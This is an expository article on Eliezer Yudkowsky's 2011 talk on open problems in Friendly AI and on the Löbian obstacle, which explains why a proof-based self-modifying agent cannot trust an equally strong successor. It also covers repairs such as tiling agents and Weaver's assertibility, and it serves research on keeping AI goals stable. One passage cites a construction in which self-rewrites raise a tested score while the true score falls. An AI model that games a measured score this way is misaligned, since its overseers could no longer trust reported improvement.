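# Yudkowsky's 2011 talk "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence" and the Löbian obstacle

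## What the 2011 talk said and how its first listeners took it

"Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence" is a short talk that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, gave at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2011. He listed technical problems that would have to be solved before building a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for people, and spent most of the talk on one of them. If a machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is a good idea, it has to show that the rewritten machine's reasoning can be trusted, and a theorem of mathematical logic gets in the way. Since 2013 this difficulty has been called the "Löbian obstacle", after the logician Martin Löb.

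Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit he had co-founded, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It did not yet do much research. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed its staff that February, they listed four full-time salaries, of which Yudkowsky's was the largest at about $80,000 a year, and spoke of laying the groundwork for a future Friendly AI team. In another interview, GiveWell (2011) asked Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, whether the institute had produced papers or tools that would help make AI friendly. Tallinn answered that he knew little of its research output, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem.

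According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, the institute founded this public conference in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and it regularly drew more than 800 people to hear about 25 speakers over two days. The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity Summit 2011* (2011) says that year's Summit was held on 15 and 16 October at the 92nd Street Y. A talk about provability was an odd fit for the programme. The advertised attractions included the quiz champion Ken Jennings on IBM's Watson and the economist Tyler Cowen on the economic effects of emerging technologies, and other speakers covered regenerative medicine and swarms of robots.

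*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's own term, for a benevolent AI and described the design features that would produce one. He later asked for something stricter. His post *What I Think, If Not Why* contrasts two ways in which a rapidly self-improving AI might turn out. In the default case, researchers with shallow insight build a program that improves itself haphazardly. Its values may drift until it can guarantee its own later changes, at which point they freeze. In the case he wanted, the AI never makes a change that could alter its values, and this guarantee holds through "a billion sequential self-modifications". The guarantee covers the criterion by which the AI searches for actions, but not what happens in the world as a result.

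The figure of a billion helps explain why he wanted proof and not just good odds. If each rewrite carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of corrupting the goals, the chance of getting through a billion rewrites with the goals intact would be about e<sup>−1000</sup>, which is effectively zero.

### The ideas behind the talk

A goal-directed agent chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve some goal. In the usual formal version, the goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. Unlike a person, a software agent can rewrite the program that chooses its actions, or write a different program and hand control to it. The resulting program is the agent's successor.

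To prove anything about a successor, the agent needs a formal theory, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a machine can check it. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because one can encode programs and proofs as numbers, Peano arithmetic can express statements about programs, including programs that search for proofs in Peano arithmetic itself. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Checking a proof shows only that its lines follow the rules, not that the theory is sound.

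Yudkowsky wanted a theory of how agents can keep stable preferences while rewriting their source code, not just a correct proof about a single rewrite. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, a short profile, gives his main concern as the obstacles to Friendly AI, among them the lack of such a "reflective decision theory". The property at stake is reflective consistency, which an agent has if it would keep its way of deciding when given the chance to rewrite it. Many ordinary-looking agents lack this property. For example, an agent might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. It can foresee that on day 30 its preference will flip and it will take the smaller sum. If it can edit its code now, it will remove whatever causes the flip.

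The closest thing to a worked-out design for such an agent was computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. *AI reflection problem*, a discussion thread that followed the talk on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had started, explains how it works. The machine starts with some program for acting in the world, which need not be a good one, and runs it while searching for proofs about its own code. Once it proves that a complete rewrite would bring more utility than leaving the code alone, it carries out the rewrite. The utility of leaving the code alone includes that of any improvements the old code might find later, so a rewrite passes the test only if it is better than waiting for another. One participant recalled that Yudkowsky interpreted Schmidhuber's "usefulness" this way in the talk, counting a modification as useful if its expected utility is at least as high as that of every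 other modification and of making none.

### The problems on the list

Yudkowsky remarked that most of the knowledge needed to build Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AI in general. The idea had already appeared in a comment to the AI researcher Shane Legg under Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*: "FAI problems are AGI problems" (AGI being artificial general intelligence), except that large parts of the solution space are ruled out as unstable. On this view, kindness is not a separate module that engineers add at the end, which explains why hardly anything on the list concerns ethics.

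Reflection took up most of the talk. *AI reflection problem* defines it as the question of how to build an AI that can prove things about its own proofs and modify itself based on them, without each modification leaving it less able to make the next. The obvious approach is to have the AI's theory prove, for every statement, that if the statement has a proof, it is true. Löb's theorem rules this out, because a theory that could prove this for every statement could prove anything, including contradictions. Those who discussed the talk in 2011 called this the reflection problem, and their accounts do not report Yudkowsky using the phrase "Löbian obstacle". That phrase is in the title of a later draft by Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff, which MIRI announced in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

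One commenter on LessWrong went through the talk's list of problems and objected that much of it amounted to ordinary utility maximisation under other names.

One item asked for a theory of logical uncertainty in agents with limited time. Ordinary probability theory handles ignorance about the world, such as whether it will rain, but it assumes that the reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. It can therefore assign only 0 or 1 to the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7, while a real agent that has not worked out the digit needs a probability in between. The commenter replied that this was a sub-problem of maximisation, and that one should not mistake one problem for three. That may be the right way to classify it, but the sub-problem still needs a solution, and in the reflection thread it turned out to matter for the main problem as well. Schmidhuber's machine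 averages over possible states of its environment but not over possible truth-values of mathematical statements. One participant pointed out that an agent cannot compute the expected utility of becoming its successor if it has neither a proof that the successor's theory is consistent nor a way to estimate the probability that it is. The same participant thought that a method for assigning a probability to, say, Goldbach's conjecture would itself be a significant step towards general AI.

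Another item was to extend Solomonoff induction to anthropic reasoning and higher-order logic. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that no real computer can carry out. It considers every program that would have printed the observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and uses the weighted mixture to predict what comes next. The method has no obvious place for the observer. If a hypothesis implies that a thousand copies of the agent exist, it is unclear how probable it is that the agent is a particular one of them. Answers to such questions are anthropic assumptions, and the list included the question of why even ideal reasoners seem to need them. The commenter replied that a utility maximiser deals with such things automatically. But a maximiser multiplies utilities by probabilities, and the dispute is about where these probabilities come from.

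Higher-order logic is relevant because all of Solomonoff's hypotheses are computer programs. None of them describes a universe containing a hypercomputer, a device that can compute what no ordinary computer can, so no amount of evidence could convince the agent that one exists. The list had an entry on making hypercomputation conceivable. The commenter called this icing on the cake and not worth anyone's time at that stage. The complaint has some force here, because nobody has ever found a hypercomputer, while every real agent runs short of time.

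Yudkowsky also wanted a better formal account of how causal and mathematical inference combine. For example, two calculators on different continents show the same answer to the same sum, though neither causes the other's answer. The simplest explanation is a fact of arithmetic, which a full description of each calculator's wiring would leave out. Standard causal models use arrows to represent physical influence but have no settled way to include that fact. The commenter doubted that there was much to do on this problem, arguing that inductive inference is general and causal inference only applies it to systems that change lawfully over time.

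The gap appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the other player is an exact copy, the two are in the position of the calculators and will make the same choice. The commenter objected to the talk's treatment of this case, arguing that an ordinary maximiser works out its utility conditional on each choice, expects its clone to choose likewise, and so cooperates. That holds for an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the clone's, which the commenter assumed without noticing that the assumption is disputed. Many decision theorists defend a different rule, by which an agent counts only what its choice can cause. An agent following that rule takes the clone's move as fixed and defects. It also fails the test of reflective consistency, because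 if it could rewrite itself before being copied, it would switch to code that cooperates.

The last item is the only one that deals directly with human values. Yudkowsky asks how to get from a detailed and psychologically realistic model of how a person decides to a utility function for that person. The commenter said that economists already had revealed preference theory, which infers what people want from what they choose, and that the hard part was compressing the result. Someone else added choice modelling and the extraction of preferences for decision-support software. The list might well have mentioned these fields, but they start from choices. If someone who means to quit smoking lights a cigarette, the choice alone does not show whether it expresses a value or a lapse. Yudkowsky's question starts from a model of the process behind the choice, where one could at least hope to find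 the difference.

### Reactions

One viewer, who had looked forward to the talk, came away "bitterly disappointed" and thought Yudkowsky came across as a novice speaker. The viewer complained that he kept remarking on how little time he had, left none for a conclusion, and near the end flashed about twenty slides past the audience to show that there was more. The viewer found these slides useless to newcomers and experts alike, and thought the talk was probably pitched at the wrong level for the audience. It also suffered by comparison with the next talk, given by the physicist Max Tegmark, a practised speaker.

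Another commenter, a sympathetic outsider, guessed that Yudkowsky was looking for potential Friendly AI researchers in the audience, not aiming for polish. The commenter thought he also wanted to show that the institute did technical work and did not spend its time on publicity or pondering morality. If so, the follow-up was lax, since people had to ask for the slides. Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined the institute as an intern in April and would soon run it, first posted the list of problems and then, with Yudkowsky's permission, the slides.

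Some people did take up the problem, though most were already LessWrong regulars. In the reflection thread, one participant asked whether a Gödel machine would ever carry out even one rewrite. It would in a simple world. If a lever gives the maximum reward, for example, the machine can easily prove that no strategy beats always pressing it. In a richer world, the best strategy may be uncomputable, or the machine's axioms may not be enough to prove that it is best. The search might then never end, so Löb's theorem would be only one of several obstacles to a rewrite.

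The same participant also wondered why the machine had to be able to rewrite all of itself. A fixed prover could replace only the program that acts in the world. It would find many easy improvements and never have to judge its own reasoning. Someone replied that the acting program might affect the prover, which would then have to reason about itself. That objection is hard to avoid for any machine that is part of the world it acts on.

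Others believed that the problem already had an answer. In a mailing-list exchange seven years earlier, Wei Dai, a computer engineer and a regular in these discussions, had proposed that the agent need only show that its successor's prover accepts exactly the same statements as its own. Someone in the thread objected that this lets the agent copy its prover but not the rule by which it decided that copying was a good idea. The same person complained that the knowledge was badly organised, since anyone who wanted to know the status of a problem Yudkowsky considered critical had to dig through old mailing-list posts.

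Muehlhauser got a similar complaint when he took questions as the institute's new executive director. One questioner quoted Yudkowsky's own remark from the Summit, said that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research, and asked what Muehlhauser would do about its "perceived and actual lack of rigor". The criticism was fair, because if Friendly AI is mostly a matter of understanding AI rigorously, ordinary AI researchers should be able to recognise good work on it, and they had seen very little. Someone else asked what the institute would give a mathematician like Terence Tao to do if he offered to work for free.

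Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2011), answered questions in December in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. The first commenter asked, if the institute was solving the most important problems in mathematics and computer science, "where is the progress?" The commenter gave it some credit for Yudkowsky's draft on decision theory, but thought the draft needed tightening and a journal's scrutiny. The commenter added that as long as the institute did not publish, people would think it lacked rigour, and outsiders might reasonably worry that they were right. "I couldn't agree more," Muehlhauser replied. He named several papers in progress and conceded that only one of them, a written version of *Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, could count as significant research progress.

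Another commenter predicted that the institute would never publish much, because it would consider most real progress too dangerous to release. Muehlhauser doubted that most of it would be too dangerous, and said that otherwise there would be no point in writing the document for the public. Yet his later *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* says that much of the technical agenda should stay secret, and that the institute had still not explained much of the rest.

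## Why a proof-based agent cannot trust an equally strong successor

Suppose an agent has a goal G and a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic plus some axioms describing the agent's surroundings. Its rule is to take an action a only after finding a proof in T of Safe(a), the statement that a serves G. One available action is to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T but searches for proofs faster. This looks like an obvious improvement, so the agent tries to prove that building the successor serves G.

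From the successor's source code, the agent can easily prove that the successor will take an action a only if it has found a proof of Safe(a). So for any action a the successor takes, the agent can conclude □Safe(a), meaning that a proof of Safe(a) exists in T. But to conclude Safe(a) itself, the agent also needs the implication □Safe(a) → Safe(a).

The agent could do without the link if it worked out in advance everything the successor would do and proved each action safe separately. But then it would have done all of the successor's thinking, and there would be little point in building the successor. A useful successor will find proofs that the agent has not found, in situations that the agent has not foreseen. The agent therefore needs the general form of the link, □P → P for every statement P about actions, which means that whatever T proves about actions is true.

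Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a milder case. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A, a sentence that would allow the machine to act. The machine can conclude only that A is provable. Before acting, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed. Even without an assistant, the machine can get stuck if it has a short proof that A is provable but the proof of A is too long to write out. Fetching an assistant's proof is a nuisance but usually possible, whereas an agent cannot fetch its successor's proofs because it has to decide before the successor has found any.

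### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □P → P, then T already proves P. Löb's 1955 paper *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin* answered the question of whether a theory can prove a sentence H that asserts its own provability. Since H is equivalent to □H, the theory proves □H → H, so by the theorem it also proves H. The theorem matters for the agent because it limits which instances of □P → P a theory can prove. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true of the whole numbers, yet it can prove □P → P only when it already proves P.

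The proof uses three facts about □, the derivability conditions, which hold for Peano arithmetic and its usual extensions:

- (a) If T proves P, then T proves □P. A machine can check the proof of P, and T is strong enough to reproduce the check.
- (b) T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Chaining two proofs together gives another proof.
- (c) T proves □P → □□P. This is fact (a), proved inside T.

It also uses a self-referential sentence. By a technique of Kurt Gödel's, one can construct for any P a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". In symbols, T proves L ↔ (□L → P). An informal relative is the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", with "provable" in place of "true". The argument then runs:

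1. T proves L → (□L → P), by the construction of L.
2. T proves □(L → (□L → P)), by (a).
3. T proves □L → (□□L → □P), by using (b) twice.
4. T proves □L → □P, because (c) supplies the □□L that line 3 asks for.
5. Suppose now that T proves □P → P. With line 4, T proves □L → P.
6. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. By (a), T proves □L, and with line 5 it proves P.

Now let P be "0 = 1". Since T proves that 0 is not 1, the statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", meaning that T is consistent. If T proves this, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent and can prove anything. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. He stated it at the end of his 1931 paper and only outlined a proof, according to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. A theory of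 this kind that proves its own soundness also proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.

Restricting the requirement to a single action helps little. For a particular action b, the agent can prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) only if T already proves Safe(b). Nor can it prove that the successor will never find a proof of Safe(b). An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof that T fails to prove even one sentence would show that T is consistent. If b is "smash the power supply", the agent cannot prove that a successor with unlimited time will never find a proof that smashing the power supply serves the goal. Nobody expects the successor to find one, but under its own rule the agent needs a proof that this won't happen.

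The problem remains even though a real machine eventually stops searching for a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem, derived by Critch in 2019, for proofs of at most k steps. Roughly, if a theory can prove that, for all large k, a statement about k is true whenever it has a short enough proof, then for all large k the theory proves the statement within the limit. The paper applies this to two copies of a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, within the limit, that the other will cooperate. For large k, both searches succeed and the copies cooperate, even though each copy's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. The proof helps make its own conclusion true, which does no harm here but would be a disaster for an agent checking whether an action is safe.

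### One proof and all future proofs

In the LessWrong discussion of November 2011, the thread's author hoped to avoid Löb's theorem by referring to particular proofs. Instead of "if a proof of P exists, then P", the agent would use "if t is a proof of P, then P", for a given string of symbols t. T proves every statement of the second form. If t is not a proof of P, a mechanical check shows this and the statement holds trivially. If t is a proof of P, then T proves P by going through the lines of t.

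But the agent has to approve the successor before it has seen any t, so it needs the statement for every possible t. As other participants pointed out, "for every t, if t is a proof of P, then P" is just another way of writing □P → P. After several rewrites, the author withdrew the idea and replaced it with a summary of the problem.

Weaver repeats an argument that shows how wide the gap is between proving each instance of a statement and proving the general statement. Logicians encode proofs as numbers. For each number g, Peano arithmetic proves that g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. It even proves that it can do this for every g, because either g encodes no such proof, and a finite computation confirms it, or g does encode one, in which case Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and proves everything, including that g encodes no such proof. Yet Peano arithmetic cannot prove the single sentence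 "no g encodes a proof of 0 = 1", because that sentence expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic.

### Descending theories

A theory can prove the soundness of a weaker one. For example, let T0 be Peano arithmetic, and let T1 be T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 extends T1 in the same way, and T3 extends T2.

An agent that uses T3 considers a successor that uses T2. From the successor's code, the agent proves that it will take an action a only if T2 proves Safe(a). T3 proves that whatever T2 proves is true, so the agent concludes Safe(a) and approves. It could also approve a successor that uses T1 or T0, but not one that uses T3. The T2 agent can in turn approve a T1 agent, and the T1 agent a T0 agent. After three handovers the T0 agent can still act, but it cannot approve a successor that uses T0. (It could go on to fragments of Peano arithmetic, some of which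 Peano arithmetic can prove consistent, but those are weaker still.)

Each successor can also prove less mathematics than the agent that built it, although the purpose of building successors was to improve. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, which grows copies of part of itself after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whichever heads he or she cuts. T0 can prove this for hydras of any given height, but it cannot prove the single statement that covers all heights. T1 can, because it proves that T0 has a proof for each height and that T0's proofs are correct.

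The first agent could start with a theory that proves the soundness of T0, T1, T2 and so on without end. It could then hand over to an agent that uses T1,000,000,000, which leaves enough steps for the billion rewrites that Yudkowsky had in mind. He compared an agent's remaining logical strength to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that gets shorter each time the cell divides. Logicians can extend the sequence of theories past all the finite numbers using infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. A very long sequence might be enough in practice, but it would not explain how people can rely tomorrow on the same reasoning they use today, without switching to something weaker.

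### Proving only that the two systems agree

Yudkowsky had raised the difficulty in October 2004, in a mailing-list thread called *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*. He argued that a Gödel machine, before switching to a new proof verifier, must prove that whatever the new verifier accepts is true. Wei Dai thought Yudkowsky had misread Schmidhuber. A new theorem prover is meant only to save time, so Dai considered it enough to show that the old and new provers accept the same statements. This claim is about the two programs and does not refer to truth, and Löb's theorem does not rule out proving it. If the two provers use the same axioms and rules, the proof may even be easy.

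Yudkowsky (2004) replied that doing the same thing faster is not always an improvement. If the machine's initial program keeps pressing a button that gives it a painful electric shock, a version twice as fast would deliver twice as many shocks. To count the speed-up as a gain, the machine has to assume that its present system works, and the question is how to build in that assumption without running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems. The agent described above has the same gap. Equivalence lets it go from "the successor's theory proves Safe(a)" to "my theory proves Safe(a)", but that is still only □Safe(a), not Safe(a).

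Yudkowsky suggested a patch with two tests. To rewrite its verifier, the machine would only have to prove that the old verifier would accept every proof the new one accepts. Any other rewrite would have to raise expected utility, assuming the verifier is correct. This would need some hardcoded parts, such as the interface between the verifier and the rest, so the machine could no longer rewrite all of itself by one criterion. Yudkowsky had not formalised the patch and warned that it might hide a catastrophic flaw. It also would not have satisfied him, because he wanted an AI that could weigh classical mathematics against intuitionistic mathematics, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false.

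Wei Dai thought separate tests were unnecessary, because one could choose the machine's axioms so that the only way to prove a new verifier useful was to prove that it accepts the same proofs as the old one, but faster. He granted that such a machine would miss many improvements and could not repair a bug in its own axioms. The next day, Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this. He had never seen a formal system for expected utility, let alone one that could prove that a theorem prover has expected utility.

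The objection from the 2011 thread, that the agent could copy its prover but not its decision rule, is more general. Suppose the agent acts on anything it can prove good on the assumption that T is consistent. It is then in effect using a stronger theory, T plus the axiom "T is consistent". A successor with the same rule would also use this stronger theory, which the agent cannot prove consistent, so the same difficulty recurs.

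Weaver examines a similar change, in which the machine may act on A after proving "A is provable" as well as after proving A. This handles the assistant's report and the proof that is too long to write out. But the machine may prove "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. A ought to be true in both cases, yet neither rule lets the machine act on it. Ignoring all mention of provability does not work either. Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves that it is consistent, then it proves that 0 = 1". Deleting the two references to proving gives "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

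### A fixed upper level

In the 2011 proposal for a fixed prover, the prover M contains the utility function and a prior over possible worlds, and works through all proofs in some theory. When M proves that another program O′ would achieve higher expected utility than the current acting program O, it installs O′ and continues. It stops if it proves that the current program is optimal. The design's inventor argued that keeping M fixed would lose little, because M could use the time it would have spent improving itself to write a self-modifying lower program.

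That last suggestion brings the obstacle back. Suppose O′ searches for proofs in the same theory as M and acts on them. To show by the natural route that O′ is better than O, M must show that what O′ proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents this, just as it would if M were replacing itself. M can install ordinary programs, or provers with weaker theories, but it cannot justify installing its equal in this way. The design makes sense if the top level of reasoning never needs to improve, but Schmidhuber wanted it to improve. *Goedel Machines*, his paper on the design, criticises earlier systems by Marcus Hutter because their fixed prover can never remove its own inefficiency, which the paper puts at a factor typically far above 10<sup>1000</sup>.

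### Whether the Gödel machine escapes

Schmidhuber's machine can modify all of its own software. Its axioms describe its hardware, its environment, its utility function and its initial code. Before switching to a new program, it must prove a statement that Schmidhuber calls a "target theorem". *Goedel Machines* proves that any such switch is globally optimal, "assuming consistency" of the axioms. According to the paper, a proof of a target theorem also covers all the later rewrites that follow from the switch, so no separate level is needed to supervise them.

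This is a fair description from the outside. A reader who believes that the axioms are sound can conclude that any target theorem the machine proves is true. The machine cannot use the soundness of the axioms as a premise in its own proofs. If it proves a target theorem, it acts on it, and Löb's theorem does not interfere. But it may be unable to prove one when the new program will itself act on proofs.

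A participant in the 2011 thread noticed that the machine does have one advantage. It compares the new program with the old one, so it does not have to show that the new program is good in any absolute sense. If both rely on the same axioms, a flaw in the axioms would harm both, and the new program might still be better. Schmidhuber thinks it may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worthwhile.

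The same participant did not regard this as a solution, because it makes the machine treat rewriting itself differently from building another agent. Suppose the machine could build a second machine running the program it is willing to switch to. The alternative is to build nothing, so it has no old program with the same flaw to compare against. It has to prove that the second machine would do good, and Löb's theorem blocks that proof, so it would refuse to build the second machine even though it would switch to the same program itself.

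The advantage may also be smaller than it looks when the machine rewrites itself. A faster proof searcher is desirable because it can find and carry out rewrites that the old one would never have reached in the time available. The machine can verify any one of these rewrites given its proof, but to approve the faster searcher it must show that a whole range of them would be improvements, and a bounded version of Löb's theorem is an obstacle to showing this. The LessWrong contributor who made this argument allowed an exception if the machine can prove that its acting program always benefits from more time. It can then speed up its proof search and commit itself to spending less time on it, but it examines no more proofs than before. The contributor presented the argument as informal, showing only that a Gödel machine would need some justification other than the intuitive one to improve itself,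 not that it never would. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, encountered the Löbian obstacle with agents whose architecture they call very similar to Schmidhuber's.

In the later paper *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove. This does not worry him, because where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". That is a good answer for truths that nobody can establish, but it works less well here, because people who accept Peano arithmetic readily accept that it is sound and would approve the successor without much trouble.

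A wider limit applies to any automatic test of rewrites. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. This result doesn't undermine a Gödel machine, which isn't designed to accept every improvement. Löb's theorem is still a problem for the machine, because it blocks a rewrite that simply copies the machine's own reasoning.

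The other option is to give up the requirement of proof. Ames (2004) suggested in an early reply to Yudkowsky that people tolerate some doubt in their decisions, and that a designed system could make this doubt arbitrarily small. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) develops a version in which each rewrite needs statistical evidence of improvement. It divides a finite total risk among all the rewrites, so under its assumptions the chance of ever accepting one that is not an improvement stays below a level the user chooses. This avoids the fixed risk per rewrite that made a billion rewrites hopeless. But the guarantee applies only to the performance measure used in the tests. Moser and colleagues constructed a chain of rewrites in which a score based on limited testing rises at every step while the true score falls.

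## Attempts to restore self-trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, kept the requirement of proof and looked for theories that would let an agent meet it. An agent "tiles", like a pattern repeated across a floor, if its way of deciding leads it to approve building agents that share its goals and decide in much the same way, so that each can approve the next. The descending theories T3, T2, T1 and T0 fail this test because the sequence ends at T0, but the draft contains two constructions that continue indefinitely.

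### Two endless sequences of agents

Herreshoff's construction uses an infinite sequence of theories, U0, U1, U2, and so on. Let C(n) be the statement that no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, Peano arithmetic can prove C(n) for any particular n by calculation, but it cannot prove that C(n) holds for every n. In outline, U0 is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "if C(0), then whatever U1 proves is true", U1 is Peano arithmetic plus "if C(1), then whatever U2 proves is true", and so on. Since U0 proves C(0), it also proves that whatever U1 proves is true. An agent that uses U0 can therefore approve a successor that uses U1, which can approve one that uses U2, and every agent in the line has at least Peano arithmetic to work with.

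It is not obvious that these theories are consistent, because the sequence has no last member from which to argue backwards. If ZFC is inconsistent, however, C(n) fails from some number N onwards, so the extra axiom of UN has no effect and UN is as reliable as Peano arithmetic. The theory before it adds only that UN is reliable, so it is reliable too, and so on back to U0. ZFC can prove all of this, and so proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, U0 is consistent. If U0 were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that too, and therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can do this only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, U0 is too.

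The other construction uses a single theory and adds a symbol κ for a whole number that the axioms never specify. The extra axiom is that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves some statement about κ, then the same statement about κ − 1 is true. Suppose, for example, that an agent takes an action only after proving that nothing bad will happen for the next κ steps, and that its successor uses the same test and the same theory. Whenever the successor acts, it has a proof that its action is harmless for κ steps, from which the agent can infer that the action is harmless for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one more step, which the agent can show to be harmless directly. That makes κ steps, so building the successor passes the agent's own test. (If κ is 0, there is nothing to show.)

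Löb's theorem does not stop this, because the axiom turns a proof of a statement about κ into a claim about κ − 1, not into the original statement. If a statement P does not mention κ, the axiom gives □P → P only when κ > 0, which the theory cannot prove.

Neither construction helps much with an agent that reasons using probabilities. The draft has only a crude extension to that case, and in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* Yudkowsky attributed the difficulty to probabilistic reasoning not being monotonic. A proof remains valid whatever else one learns, so if the successor has a proof that an action is safe, nothing the agent knows can invalidate it. But new evidence can change a probability, so if the successor considers an action 95% likely to be safe, 95% may be the wrong figure for an agent that knows something the successor does not.

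Yudkowsky also had no good rule for how agents with limited computing time should choose a successor. They cannot search for the best possible one, and a rule that accepts any successor above some threshold is too weak. Schmidhuber's rule compares a rewrite with leaving the code unchanged, but Yudkowsky considered it underspecified.

### The procrastination paradox

Weaver called both constructions clever but thought they had a "nonstandard flavor" that was probably unavoidable. A simple decision problem shows why this is true of Herreshoff's sequence in a precise sense.

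Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step, running the same code. Fallenstein and Soares describe the agent reasoning that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still be pressed eventually. Since the button gets pressed either way, it concludes that waiting is fine. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

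Agents that use U0, U1, U2 and so on can reason in this way, because each can prove that the next one's theory is right. All of their theories then prove that someone will press the button, which is false. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that this is unavoidable. If each theory in an endless sequence proves the full soundness of the next, all of them prove falsehoods about the whole numbers. The theories can still be consistent. A theory can prove "someone presses the button at some time" and also prove, for each particular time, that nobody presses it then. No finite proof combines these into a contradiction.

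Fallenstein repaired the sequence by restricting each theory's axiom about the next to statements of the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds", where a calculation can settle each case. For example, such-and-such could be "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". If such a statement is false, it fails at some particular time, and Peano arithmetic can verify the failure. A consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove a false statement of this kind, and the theories in the new sequence are all sound. "Someone presses the button at some time" has a different form, so an agent can no longer use its successor's proof of it to justify waiting.

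The restriction still allows some goals beyond avoiding harm. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that values later rewards less, so its total possible reward is finite. The agent must prove that an action earns at least as much as a default policy. They restate this as the claim that, for every pair of cut-off times, the action's reward up to one cut-off, plus the most it could still earn afterwards, is at least the default's reward up to the other. A calculation can check each pair, so the repaired theories cover the claim.

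The repair does not work for Gödel machines, because a Gödel machine's default is to remain a Gödel machine. It cannot prove that its theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could verify any policy, and might verify the best one. So the machine cannot prove that any particular rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button, because Löb's theorem prevents it from justifying the decision to wait. The same obstacle blocks harmless rewrites, so a repair has to allow those rewrites while still blocking the bad argument for waiting.

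### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver supplements proof with the notion of assertibility. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a formal proof in any particular theory. His axioms allow the inference from P to "P is assertible" but not the reverse, because the reverse inference would assume that every justification is sound, including those that rely on that inference. He also drops the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

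Even a sentence L that amounts to "L is not assertible" does not make these axioms inconsistent. If L holds, then L is assertible by the permitted step, which contradicts what L says. So L is false. In most theories of truth, the falsity of such a sentence would immediately lead to another contradiction. Here it shows only that if L were assertible, a contradiction would be assertible too.

Weaver then adds an axiom stating that the other axioms are all assertible. The resulting theory can prove that each of its own theorems is assertible, by going through a proof line by line and showing that every inference rule preserves assertibility. This is less than proving that the theorems are true, so it does not conflict with Löb's theorem. Finally, Weaver changes the agent's rule so that if P would allow an action, "P is assertible" also allows it. The agent can now act on its assistant's report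 that A is provable without checking the proof. It can also act on "either A is true or A is provable", because A is assertible in both cases.

How much to trust an agent of this kind depends on its underlying theory. If that theory's axioms include the false statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the extended theory is still consistent but proves that "0 = 1" is assertible, and the agent would act on that. Weaver shows that this cannot happen if the underlying theory is sound. The agent cannot prove that the theory is sound, so the designers have to supply that belief.

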